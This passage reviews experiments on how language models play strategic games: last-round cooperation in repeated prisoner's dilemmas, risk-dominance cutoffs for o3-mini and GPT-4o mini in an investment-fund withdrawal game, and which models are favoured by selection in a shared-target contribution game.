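In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages cooperated in 89% to 95% of choices through the fifteenth and last round. The prompt gave the current round number but nothing about when the game would end, so there is no δ to compare with either threshold.

A known last round removes that ambiguity. Pal and colleagues told pairs of models that they would play exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, but the other four models cooperated to the end. Defecting in the last round earns more whatever the other player does, so doubt about the other player cannot explain why these four cooperated. Embrey and colleagues found that people learn to defect in the last round.

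### A coordination game in which risk varies

Language models follow risk dominance much more closely in a game about withdrawing money from an investment fund. In Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, 30 of a fund's 50 investors each choose whether to withdraw now or stay. Withdrawing pays 1. If n investors withdraw, staying pays on average

2θ · [50 − n(1+λ)] / (50 − n).

Here θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy, and λ is the extra cost of selling assets to pay those who leave. A higher λ makes staying worse when others withdraw. If nobody withdraws, λ has no effect, and staying is worthwhile whenever θ is above 0.50. Varying λ therefore changes the risk of staying without affecting when the better equilibrium exists, much as lowering S does in the prisoner's dilemma.

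Anand and colleagues apply risk dominance to 30 players by asking which action is better if the others are equally likely to stay or withdraw. This gives the cutoffs in the table if the other 29 choose independently.

| λ | Staying together is an equilibrium above | Staying is risk-dominant above | Withdrawing together is an equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | θ = 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

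OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, played without seeing earlier rounds. At λ = 0.05, all agents withdrew when θ was below about 0.51, and almost none did above it. At λ = 0.35, all withdrew below about 0.60. The observed cutoff rose by about as much as the risk-dominance cutoff, whereas it would not have changed if agents had chosen the better equilibrium whenever it existed. Risk dominance fits less well above the cutoff at λ = 0.35, where some agents kept withdrawing until θ exceeded 0.85.

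The agents were copies of one model, but the prompt described them only as investors in the same fund. An agent that expected all the others to choose as it did would have stayed whenever θ was above 0.50, regardless of λ. The observed shift suggests that o3-mini did not reason this way.

GPT-4o mini also switched near the risk-dominance cutoff, but raising λ moved its switching point only about half as far. Showing it the previous round's result made the switch from withdrawing to staying more gradual. Asking it to explain its reasoning before deciding also made the switch more gradual when it could see that result, but caused erratic jumps when it could not.

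Q-learners in the same game also switched near the risk-dominance cutoff when θ fully determined the fund's return. Anand and colleagues then made the fund pay 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The Q-learners now withdrew even at some values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did. A single Q-learner with no other active investors made the same mistake, so doubt about what others would do was not the main cause. The language models' behaviour did not depend on the type of fund, probably because their prompt stated the odds, which the Q-learners had to estimate from experience.

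This is the clearest evidence that language models respond to risk when the better equilibrium is equally available. But the fund game has only one round, and the prompt states the payoff from each choice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model has to work out the value of future cooperation for itself. None of the repeated-game experiments above lowered S while keeping T, R, P and δ fixed, so they can't show whether the existence threshold or the risk criteria fit better.

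### Choosing between models

Even if each model's behaviour is fixed, the mix of models in use can change as people switch to models that earn more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies this in a game where players contribute towards a shared target and may lose what they kept if the group misses it. When players compared earnings only within one small group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. Groups then reached the target less often than if players had picked models at random.

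In larger populations, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the chance of losing everything was moderate or high, and groups of only that model achieved the best possible joint outcome. When the chance was low, Qwen3-235B won in large populations too, and the joint outcome was far below the best possible. The winners also changed when selection was weak or one of the candidate models was removed.
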